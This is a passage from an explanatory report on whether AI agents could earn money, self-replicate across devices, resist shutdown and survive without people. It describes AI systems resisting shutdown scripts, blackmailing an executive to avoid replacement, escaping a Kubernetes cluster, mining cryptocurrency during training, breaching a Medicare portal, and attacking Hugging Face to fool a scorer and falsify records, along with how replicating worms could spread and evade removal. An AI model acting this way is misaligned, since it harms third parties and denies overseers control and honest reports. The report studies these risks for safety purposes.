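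In the summer of 2026, Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of its own rules. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it wrote itself. Agents can also "remember" things that never happened. During the first month of Project Vend, Claude told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and later said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer.

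An agent can also fail by going idle, which produces no error message. Almost all of the seven agents at Bottleneck Labs chose to sleep for most of their 72 hours, and the one that ran on Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. A supervisor would not have intervened, because the harness was working normally. The best models in Vending-Bench 2 avoid this problem, at least in simulation, and keep using their tools at a steady rate through the whole year.

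An AI system also has to keep its accounts working. Companies close accounts that break their rules, and access keys, domain names and payment cards expire. Software can renew some of these automatically, but a company may send a code to a phone or ask for an identity document. When Moltbook reset its agents' logins, most of the agents that Li had classed as autonomous never reappeared in the data.

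Agents can sometimes replace an account they lose, but they may lose the replacement for the same reason. When Qwen 3.8 reached the sending limit on its email account, it bought a subscription to a second service, which blocked it after another 113 messages. It then switched to sending invoices, because the payment company would email them to the recipients. Grok 4.5 did much the same after its email reached a limit. Both agents were good at getting round obstacles, but they kept sending the unwanted messages that had caused them.

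## Could people shut down an AI system that had spread?

Most AI systems today are easy to stop, because the model runs on servers that its developer owns or rents. If OpenAI stopped serving a model, every agent that used it would fail at its next step, no matter how much money the agent had or where its harness was running. Stopping a system is harder when its copies run on many machines that belong to different people.

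### Systems with one operator

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A large model would need much longer to copy its weights elsewhere. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the strongest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model would fill 5,000 gigabytes and take about 11 hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Data centres have faster connections, but hardly any could send that much data out in 35 seconds.

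The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, so the total delay also depends on how soon staff notice a problem. The halt stops only the model's output. If an agent had already started an ordinary program on another company's server, that program would keep running until somebody there found it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined whether agents inside AI companies could set up a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at all four companies studied could plausibly start a small one, for example to get more computing power, but could not keep it going against a serious response. Wiblin explains in a discussion of the report on the Effective Altruism Forum that the models were still too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage. METR also found weaknesses in how the agents were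 monitored.

In a serious response, a company's staff can halt every agent, cancel every login and reinstall the machines, and the main downside is lost work. OpenAI did a milder version of this in July when it shut down its training-environment service. But METR's reassurance also depends on the weakness of the models available in early 2026, and that part may already be out of date. The GPT-6 Astra models that broke into AISI's hardened network came out months later. METR was planning a second round of tests when Wiblin discussed the first.

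### Copies with no common operator

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't shut it down. Deleting the weights from Hugging Face would prevent new downloads from that site, but every existing copy would still work. To shut the system down, people would have to stop each running copy, and anyone who still had the weights could start another.

| Where the copies run | Who can stop them | What makes this difficult |
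|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | Somebody has to notice the problem |
| Rented servers | The cloud company | It has to work out which customers are running the system, and they may move to another company |
| Hacked company servers | Each server's owner | The owner has to find the intruder and close every way back in |
| Hacked household devices | Each device's owner | Most owners never check, and some manufacturers never send security updates |

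METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication treated avoiding shutdown as a separate step because of cases like those in the lower three rows. AISI warns that the risks of autonomous replication "may be especially difficult to reverse". Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research suggested a rogue AI may soon be impossible to shut down. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly replied in the same article that the environments in Palisade's tests were "soft jelly".

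The size of a model's weights gives defenders one advantage. Security experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic, if somebody was monitoring it. This is a good argument for large models in well-run companies, but a weaker one for a small model in a home. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 5 gigabytes, which a television box can receive in an hour of high-resolution video. The box's traffic would look unusual only when it began sending gigabytes to other devices, and few households would notice.

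Patching, the usual defence against worms, would be less effective against the worm that Guan and colleagues built, because that worm can try another attack if one fails. No company could cut off the worm's access to its model either, because the model is open-weight.

The worm in their tests still needed GPUs, which are far less common than household devices. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers asked whether a replicator could run without GPUs.

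### A model on 15 television boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android television boxes. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to stop because it would have no central point to switch off. Their evidence comes from several separate experiments.

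In one, they ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on 15 Android boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an account from a Chinese news site, the researchers divided the model by hand and gave each box two of its layers, the stages of calculation that a model performs in sequence. The boxes passed their results from one to the next over a local network and together produced 0.39 tokens per second.

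At that speed, a 500-token reply takes more than 20 minutes, and a day's output is about 34,000 tokens. An agent that made few mistakes might still be able to install itself on another device in a day or two. Generating the 60 million tokens needed for a simulated year of Vending-Bench would take nearly five years.

Few homes have 15 television boxes, so a real replicator would usually have to connect boxes in different homes over the internet, which would add delay. It would also have to keep running when people unplugged them. If each box were online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be online together only 46% of the time. Spare boxes could fill the gaps, but each copy would then need more than 15. Switching off one box would barely affect a large network of copies, as 华尔街见闻 notes, but it could stop the copy that was using it.

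A second experiment tested whether small models could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, successfully set up a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on eight of nine types of hardware, which included a Mac and a small computer board for robots. Unfamiliar hardware is a realistic obstacle because software that works on one machine often fails on another due to a missing driver or an incompatible version.

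The researchers also had the harness replace each stuck agent with a new one, which received the earlier agent's error messages, failed strategies and advice. Over six generations of Qwen3.5-9B agents, the success rate at setting up inference rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, without any further training. If set-up were the main obstacle to spreading, the rise from 45% to 84% would nearly double the number of new copies from the same number of attempts.

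Access to a much stronger model helped Qwen3.5-9B less than the notes did. According to 华尔街见闻, it could query Claude Opus 4.8 for advice but failed to come up with useful questions. This suggests that cutting a worm off from models run by companies would not necessarily slow it down.

### The eight-device test

In the most widely reported experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested the whole copying cycle on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and were isolated from the internet. They put a worm on one machine, and it had to find the others, copy its files to them, set up a working model on each and start the next generation. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the cycle. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made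 mistakes when combining them.

*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) notes that the emulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. GLM-5.2 installed Llama-3.1-8B on each device. The worm in this test therefore had a central point to switch off. If the researchers had stopped the server, Llama would have kept running on the devices, but the spread would have ended unless Llama could direct it, and smaller models had failed at that.

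Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the prompts told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login, and he wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed." The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the technology site The Register made similar criticisms.

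Kurtzer is right that GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. The experiments show separately that a fairly capable model can run on cheap machines, that a small model can install another one on most hardware, and that a large model can direct the spread of a small one. No single model did all three, which a working replicator would have to do. The smaller models' failures suggest that combining the steps is a large part of the difficulty.

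The objection about open access is right about the success rate, which Zhou and Freeman call an upper bound. But it doesn't show that the scenario is unrealistic, because many real devices are badly protected. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hacked devices under an attacker's control), infected more than 2 million devices at its peak, most of them cheap television boxes and routers. An AI worm could probably use the same openings as this conventional malware. Guan and colleagues' worm also had to gain access by itself, although the machines it attacked had flaws planted in them.

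Because these experiments, like Palisade's, used explicit instructions, they provide no evidence about whether an AI system would spread without being told to. But a worm would be just as hard to remove if a criminal had told it to spread. Kurtzer's point that the researchers' software launched the programs is even weaker, since a worm would carry its own harness.

### The forecast for small models

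Zhou and Freeman predict that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate. As of 5 December, more than three weeks of the forecast period remain, and the October results are still the main evidence about how close small models are to GLM-5.2.

Palisade's tests make the forecast more plausible, since Qwen3.6-27B, a model within this size limit, had already copied itself across three machines in succession by May. But those machines had data-centre GPUs, and the agent had the location of each one. A model that matched GLM-5.2 on the eight-device test could be too large for one television box. It would then have to find about 15 boxes, divide itself among them and reorganise itself whenever one went offline. Zhou and Freeman divided the model themselves, so a small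 model could reach the forecast level on time without being able to spread across television boxes.

A network of television boxes would also have little computing power. A botnet as large as Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies if each copy used 15 devices. 华尔街见闻 reports an estimate of 80,000 tokens per second for the whole network, about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips can produce. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens per second per copy, the network would produce only about 52,000, so the estimate presumably assumes a faster set-up. Either way, an AI company has vastly more computing power. The danger of such a network would come mainly from how long it lasted and what its devices could reach.

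### Growth against removal

Whether people could get rid of a replicator depends on how fast it spreads and how fast they remove it. Suppose the number of infected devices doubles every three days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's "doubling time of days" but is only an assumption. The growth rate *g* is then ln 2 / 3, or about 0.231 per day. If defenders remove copies at a rate *m*, the number of infected devices after *t* days is

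*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^((*g* − *m*) × *t*)

where *N*₀ is the number at the start. Without any removal, 100 devices become a million in about 40 days, after just over 13 doublings. The population shrinks only if *m* is larger than *g*, so defenders have to remove copies at a rate of more than about 23% per day. This is a continuous rate. It means that about 21% of the devices infected on one morning are clean by the next.

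| Removal rate per day | What happens to the population | Time for 100 devices to become a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | It doubles every 3 days | 40 days |
| 10% | It doubles every 5.3 days | 70 days |
| 20% | It doubles every 22 days | 297 days |
| 23.1% | It stays the same | Never |
| 30% | It halves every 10 days | Never |
| 50% | It halves every 2.6 days | Never |

A partial effort can delay the spread by months. Removing copies at 20% per day would not stop the replicator, but it would reach its millionth device in the tenth month instead of the sixth week, and manufacturers could fix many devices in the meantime.

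At the threshold removal rate of 23.1% per day, a device stays infected for an average of 1/0.231 days, or about 4.3 days. Each copy makes an average of one new copy in that time, so the population is stable. If defenders remove the average copy sooner, the replicator dies out. A company with a security team could plausibly remove copies from its own machines within four days, but the owner of an infected television box that still plays films normally might not notice anything for years.

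Delay makes the same removal rate harder to achieve. If defenders began after 20 days, about 10,000 devices would be infected, and removing 30% per day would mean cleaning about 3,000 on the first day. If they began after 40 days, about a million would be infected, and they would have to clean about 300,000 on the first day. Even if they kept up that rate, reaching the last device would take about 200 days. The last few would probably take longest because they would be the hardest to find.

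Defenders can also slow the spread. Halving the number of devices that each copy could get into would raise the doubling time to about six days and lower the threshold to about 12% per day. Britain, for example, has banned weak default passwords on new connected devices, though the ban doesn't cover devices that people already own. The formula also leaves out the limited supply of vulnerable devices. Growth would slow as the replicator ran out of them, and the number of copies would level off well before the replicator reached every device on the internet.

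The three-day doubling time is slow for malware. Mirai, a worm that infected cameras and home routers in 2016, initially doubled about every 75 minutes. At that pace, 100 infected devices would have become a million in under 17 hours, although Mirai levelled off at a few hundred thousand. An AI worm that took days to double would give defenders weeks to respond if somebody recognised it early.

### Botnet takedowns

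Police, companies and researchers have dealt with networks of hacked computers for more than 20 years. They have usually attacked the means of control, because that is faster than cleaning each machine.

| Botnet | What people did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker | From 2009, companies blocked the web addresses where it looked for orders | Its operators lost control, but Microsoft still detected it on about 1.7 million computers in late 2011 |
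| Gameover Zeus | In 2014, police and researchers cut the links between infected computers and redirected them to a harmless server | The number of infected computers fell by 31% in about six weeks |
| Mirai | American investigators caught its three creators, who pleaded guilty in 2017 | Others kept building new versions from the published source code |
| Emotet | In 2021, police in eight countries took over its servers and used them to send out an update that removed it | It largely disappeared, then returned about ten months later |

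The Conficker and Gameover Zeus operations succeeded even though many computers stayed infected, because a conventional botnet needs orders to do much harm. A computer that still had Conficker but could not reach its operators was mostly a nuisance. If an AI worm ran its own model, each remaining copy could keep choosing and attacking targets without orders, so cutting the copies off from an operator would achieve much less.

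The closest precedent for a network without a central server is Gameover Zeus, whose infected computers passed orders to one another. Investigators beat it by feeding those computers false information about their neighbours. A replicator that shared notes between copies might have a similar weakness. Defenders could plant notes containing bad advice or instructions to stop, just as attackers plant instructions in an agent's email. This is speculative, since a replicator could try to check where its notes came from.

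Mirai is a closer parallel for open-weight models. Restarting an infected camera erased the worm from its memory, but if the owner hadn't changed the password, another infected device could reinfect it within minutes. The arrests did not remove the source code from the internet, and stopping every copy of an AI worm would not remove its weights either.

These operations also show how slowly people clean infected machines. The US Department of Justice reported that Gameover Zeus infections fell by 31% in six weeks, which corresponds to a removal rate of about 0.9% per day. Against a replicator that doubled every three days, defenders would need a rate of 23% per day, about 25 times as high. The comparison isn't exact, because the operation had already cut off the botnet's control, so cleaning the remaining computers was less urgent. But cleaning alone would still have to become many times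 faster to stop such a replicator.

Preventing new infections is therefore more promising than removing existing ones. Internet providers can block the type of connection that a worm uses to get in, which protects millions of homes without any action by their owners. This would work well against the worm in the eight-device test, which had only one way in, but less well against a worm like Guan and colleagues', which could look for other ways in. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends making systems harder to infect, but also preparing for a world where replicators are "here to stay". Even if providers stopped all further spread, a million infected devices, falling by 0.9% per day, would take about 11 weeks to halve and more than four years to disappear.

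## Do AI systems act to keep themselves running without being asked?

In the replication experiments so far, people told the agents to copy themselves. A system that copied itself unasked, or resisted being switched off, would be harder to guard against because nobody would have planned it. There is a long-standing theoretical reason to expect such behaviour, and since 2025 there has also been evidence from staged tests and from real incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks.

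### Why a goal might lead to self-preservation

Suppose Ana tells her always-on agent to make sure every client gets an answer by Friday, then decides on Wednesday to shut it down. If some clients are still waiting, the shutdown makes it less likely that they will all get answers in time. An agent whose only goal was to get those answers out by Friday would have a reason to stop her, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on.

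Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that, unless its designers took special care, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself to other machines and acquire resources, because all of these would help it win games. Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. Some means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for a very wide range of goals, so we could expect a capable agent to pursue them even if we don't know its goal.

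The argument has four premises:

- The system is pursuing an outcome that it has not yet reached.
- The outcome is more likely if the system keeps running.
- The system can work this out and has some way to act on it.
- Nothing else the system is trying to do, such as obeying its user, outweighs the benefit.

A simple inequality shows how they fit together. Let *p* be the probability of reaching the outcome if the agent keeps running, *q* the probability if it shuts down, *V* the value the agent places on the outcome, and *c* the cost it attaches to resisting, including any weight it gives to obedience. Resisting is worthwhile for the agent only if

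(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *c*

If Ana will answer the remaining clients herself, *q* is about as high as *p* and the agent gains nothing by staying on. It also gains nothing if the task is impossible, because both probabilities are zero. The argument therefore gives reason to expect an agent to protect itself only when its task depends on the agent staying on.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the argument for idealised agents in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can either shut down or go on to reach one of nine other end states, and its goal gives each of the ten a random value. Shutting down has the highest value only one time in ten, so staying on is better for 90% of possible goals. But training doesn't assign goals at random, and the proof assumes that the agent always makes the best choice for its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024),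 J. Dmitri Gallow reached a weaker conclusion, that random desires would bias a rational agent towards keeping its options open and preserving its desires. He found no such bias towards self-preservation or gaining resources as such.

The main objection is that trained models need not pursue goals so consistently. A language model learns from human writing and then from rewards on many separate tasks, some of which reward it for following instructions. It may pursue a goal in one run and not in the next. This is a good reason to doubt that every advanced AI system will protect itself. The objection is weaker for agents that work on one task for days, because an agent that holds a goal only until the task ends still has a reason to resist being shut down before then. Developers also reward persistence, because customers want agents that finish difficult work.

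Models might resist shutdown even if the argument is wrong, because their training text includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. A model in a similar situation may continue the story.

### Tests with a shutdown warning

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research tested what models do when a shutdown would interrupt their work. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), they gave each model a series of simple maths problems on a computer it could control. After the third problem, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. The researchers had instructed the model in its prompt to allow the shutdown. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the problems.

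The wording of the prompt had a large effect. In an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when the prompt told it to allow shutdown, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. The later paper covered 13 models, and the highest rate of interference for any combination of model and prompt was 97%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models resisted shutdown mostly because they were confused about priorities. The prompt told them to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning during the test was about completing the task, not survival. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added to the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over the remaining problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and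 o4-mini all stopped resisting.

This is strong evidence that over-pursuit of the task explains much of the result. A model with a powerful drive to survive probably wouldn't give it up because of one sentence about priorities. In the inequality, the added sentence raises *c*, and a few maths problems are worth little.

Palisade replied that ambiguity couldn't fully explain the resistance, because some models still resisted under its own clearer instructions. It also found that models resisted more often if the prompt said they would never run again after the shutdown. Pursuing the task too hard doesn't explain this effect, because the added statement doesn't change how many maths problems are left. A learned tendency towards self-preservation would explain it, but so would imitation, since "you will never run again" is the kind of line that comes before resistance in a story.

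Palisade also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. This matters whatever the models' motive, because developers can't foresee every conflict between a task and a shutdown, so they rely on standing rules to cover the ones they miss.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

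Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, gave models a stronger reason to resist and a more harmful way to do so. Each model acted as an email agent at a fictional company, with a goal such as promoting American competitiveness. From the emails, it could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

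Anthropic then varied the story to find out what caused the blackmail. The models did not blackmail anyone when the agent faced neither replacement nor a conflict with its goal. Many still did when the company planned to replace the agent but their goals did not conflict. This is some of the best evidence for self-preservation as a tendency separate from pursuing an assigned goal, because the agent's goal gave it little reason to object to being replaced.

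But the scenario was highly artificial. Anthropic deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, and it placed the affair and the deadline close together in a small set of emails. A reader of fiction would guess what is supposed to happen next, and language models are very good at such guesses. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticised research on AI scheming more broadly, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers in that field relied on striking anecdotes, used weak controls and read human motives into what they observed.

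Francesca Gomez's *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a later replication, supports the point about alternatives. Gomez ran the scenario 66,600 times with ten models. The models blackmailed the executive in about 39% of runs on average, but in only about 1% when they had a channel for raising concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. They evidently didn't favor blackmail over this alternative. The result doesn't show whether they were trying to avoid being replaced, because a guaranteed pause also delays the replacement.

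### Copying under realistic pressure

Neither test gave a model the chance to copy itself. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026), a study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested 21 models on tasks in which copying themselves would be useful, but did not tell them to do it. Each model had ten trials in each of two situations. The agents ran on Kubernetes, software that companies use to run many copies of a service across a group of machines.

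In one scenario, the agent's service was overloaded, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service to free up resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. It could add copies that the process would remove again, or it could set up a separate deployment that the process couldn't reach. The researchers call the second option an escape. The table shows some of the results.

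| Model | Made more copies than needed when overloaded | Made more copies than needed when losing copies | Set up a separate deployment when losing copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% | 70% |
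| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under pressure. That is a strong description of what happened, since adding copies is the normal way to relieve an overloaded service, and engineers often automate it. The Claude and GPT models also ran outside the group of machines, so each new "copy" was more harness software that called the same model. The agents that made too many copies misjudged how many they needed, which would waste a company's money but doesn't suggest that they wanted to spread.

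The second situation comes closer to self-preservation, because the agents worked against a process that their operator had set up. But each agent's prompt described its "primary mission" as keeping its service continuously available, and the researchers counted an escape as completing the task. As in Palisade's test, the agent had to choose between two things its operator apparently wanted. The Claude models, which had been the most restrained when overloaded, were among the quickest to escape, perhaps because they were better at carrying out the mission.

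A separate comparison better tests whether a threat to the agent itself makes a difference. The researchers ran the overloaded-service test again with four of the models, this time forbidding them to use any of the cluster's resources. They then repeated it with an added warning that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. With the warning, o4-mini copied itself in three of ten trials, up from two, which the study describes as a "concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake". The other three models copied themselves as often as before, so the total rose from 21 of 40 trials to 22, which is no evidence of self-preservation.

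The ban's effects varied widely between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying completely, while Qwen3-32B without reasoning still made copies in nine of ten trials. The study praises the Claude models for stopping, but in its own results Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten trials.

The study also claims that written reasoning makes models more restrained. This was true of the Qwen models when they were overloaded, but when Qwen3-32B was losing copies, it made too many new ones in 70% of trials with reasoning and 40% without. The study reports a lower risk score with reasoning (0.70) than without (0.85). These scores appear to be swapped, because under the study's formula, a model that made too many copies in 40% of trials can't score above 0.70.

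### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The staged tests all presented the model with a conflict, but developers have also reported harmful behaviour that they were not looking for. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team linked to Alibaba, describes an incident during the training of ROME, an agent for programming and similar work. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about traffic from the team's training servers. The researchers first treated this as an ordinary security problem, but the alarms kept returning. They then checked their training records and found that the alarms coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

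The agent opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its assigned tasks. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

To support itself by mining, the agent would have had to keep the proceeds in a wallet it controlled and spend them on computing power. The report doesn't describe it doing either. Mining would not have prolonged the agent's run either, because each training episode ends anyway. Many people still saw the mining as an AI system trying to earn its own money, and an agent that wanted to pay for its own servers might well start that way.

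Mining cryptocurrency doesn't obviously help with a programming exercise, so over-pursuit of the task isn't a convincing explanation. The agent may have stumbled on mining software while trying out commands, or reproduced something from its training text. The team published too little about the episodes to tell whether either happened. The ROME episodes are good evidence that training can produce costly behaviour nobody requested, but they provide little evidence of its purpose.

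### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

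OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories between 10 and 13 July. It describes their actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. The details support that explanation, although OpenAI has an interest in it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that the agents discussed with each other. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work.

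METR had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. It examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. In 97 cases, the reasoning mentioned getting information about, or access to, the scorer, which was the program that would mark their work. In 89, it mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and in 21, helping other agents. METR does not list staying in operation among the motives. The agents had found a way to calculate the hidden codes without breaking into anything, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. They were looking for clues on Hugging Face about how to fool the scorer.

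Some agents gave up their own runs to help the group learn how the scorer worked, which required submitting work early or trying something that might crash their machine. The coordinating agents recruited others that had little budget left or believed the scorer would fail them anyway. One recruit with a very large remaining budget first objected that ending its run would lose its chance of success. It wrote "Sacrifice rational" after concluding that this chance was already close to zero.

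Omohundro's argument allows for this reasoning, though an agent with a strong drive to preserve itself would not reason this way. If an agent can't complete its task, continuing to run does nothing for the task, so under the inequality the agent has no reason to resist its end. The same argument predicts that an agent will hold back when it still has a chance of completing its task, and some agents did. The agent that had first proposed these experiments withdrew its own experiment shortly before submitting it, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

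The agents did preserve their shared project. They backed up their notes in case their machines reset, and some passed on what they had learned to other agents as their runs ended. A later set of agents found the message board and adopted its conventions. Fortune (2026) reports a similar case on a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. Of these incidents, this came closest to resisting a shutdown, although the agents were protecting a means of communication and not their own runs.

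The models' willingness to help each other probably came from training. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes they generalised this to channels they were not supposed to use. Training also rewarded some of the cheating. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a hidden piece of software gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

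The agents generally recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few considered telling a human, but METR found none that did.

The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them, which weakens the evidence. The investigators noticed no lies from the model but could not rule them out, and they did not check the classification of motives closely. Still, 97 out of 100 would still be a majority even with many errors. The agents' written reasoning is also more credible because they made little effort to disguise it, even while they tried to falsify the records of their actions.

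### The Medicare portal

A month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. Officials said the agent was carrying out a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026).

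The breach happened on 18 June, but OpenAI says it found out only in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays OpenAI's account, the agent reached four government systems in total, and OpenAI notified the government on 10 September.

Over-pursuit is the natural explanation. An agent with a question about health looked for data on a health website and went beyond the files it was allowed to read. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it tried to stay on the government's servers or copy itself there. But outside investigators have not published an analysis of this agent's reasoning like the one METR published for Hugging Face, so this conclusion rests on the task and on what officials and OpenAI have disclosed. The two-month delay also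 shows that a developer may not notice what an agent has done until long after its run has ended.

### What the tests and incidents show together

The tests and the incidents have different weaknesses. In a test, researchers can change one sentence and observe the effect, but they choose the situation, and the model may treat it as fiction. The incidents caused real damage, and nobody had given the agents a story about survival to continue. But there are only a few, and people learned of them through alarms or reviews, so an agent that kept itself running without triggering either might not appear in this record.

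Both kinds of evidence support the view that AI systems tend to keep pursuing a task beyond the limits that people set. This tendency explains most of the shutdown resistance, the escapes in the Shanghai study and the attack on Hugging Face, and probably the Medicare breach. It also fits Anthropic's experiment in which agents with incompatible tasks shut down each other's programs. The evidence for self-preservation as a separate tendency is much weaker. It is mainly that some agents resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even without a conflict over their goal, and that models resisted more when told they would never run again. Both results come from staged tests of models that developers have since replaced, and imitation is hard to rule out in such tests.

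The tendency to over-pursue tasks also depends heavily on circumstances. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, but only about 1,200 used the main message board. Of the 533 already active there when the attack began, more than 90% took part. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the harness and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A single rate for "the model" would be misleading because the same weights behave very differently in another harness or with an impossible task. These conditions matter more because METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment.

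Models that recognise a test make the rates harder still to interpret. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since the model may have been more inclined to call the situation real when it was already taking the story seriously. If the belief did cause it, a model could appear to improve without changing its behaviour in real situations. A model with the same two rates that recognised the test 95% of the time would blackmail the executive in only about 9% of runs:

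0.95 × 6.5% + 0.05 × 55.1% ≈ 8.9%

Newer models recognise tests more often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports much less misbehaviour of this kind than in earlier models, but also that the model often remarked that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The improvement was therefore probably partly real and partly a result of the model recognising the test.

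However, recognising a test doesn't always make a model more careful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation, which led them to look for a way to fool the scorer. They seem to have treated a real company's servers as another place to look for clues.

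## Could AI systems survive without people?

An AI system that earned its own money, spread to thousands of machines and resisted being switched off would still need people to run power stations and make chips. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a milestone for when that need would end, which she called a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Cotra wanted a milestone easier to picture than "artificial general intelligence", a term that forecasters use in very different ways. The milestone is also directly relevant to the risk of human extinction, because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would bring about their own end too.

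### A property of an industry

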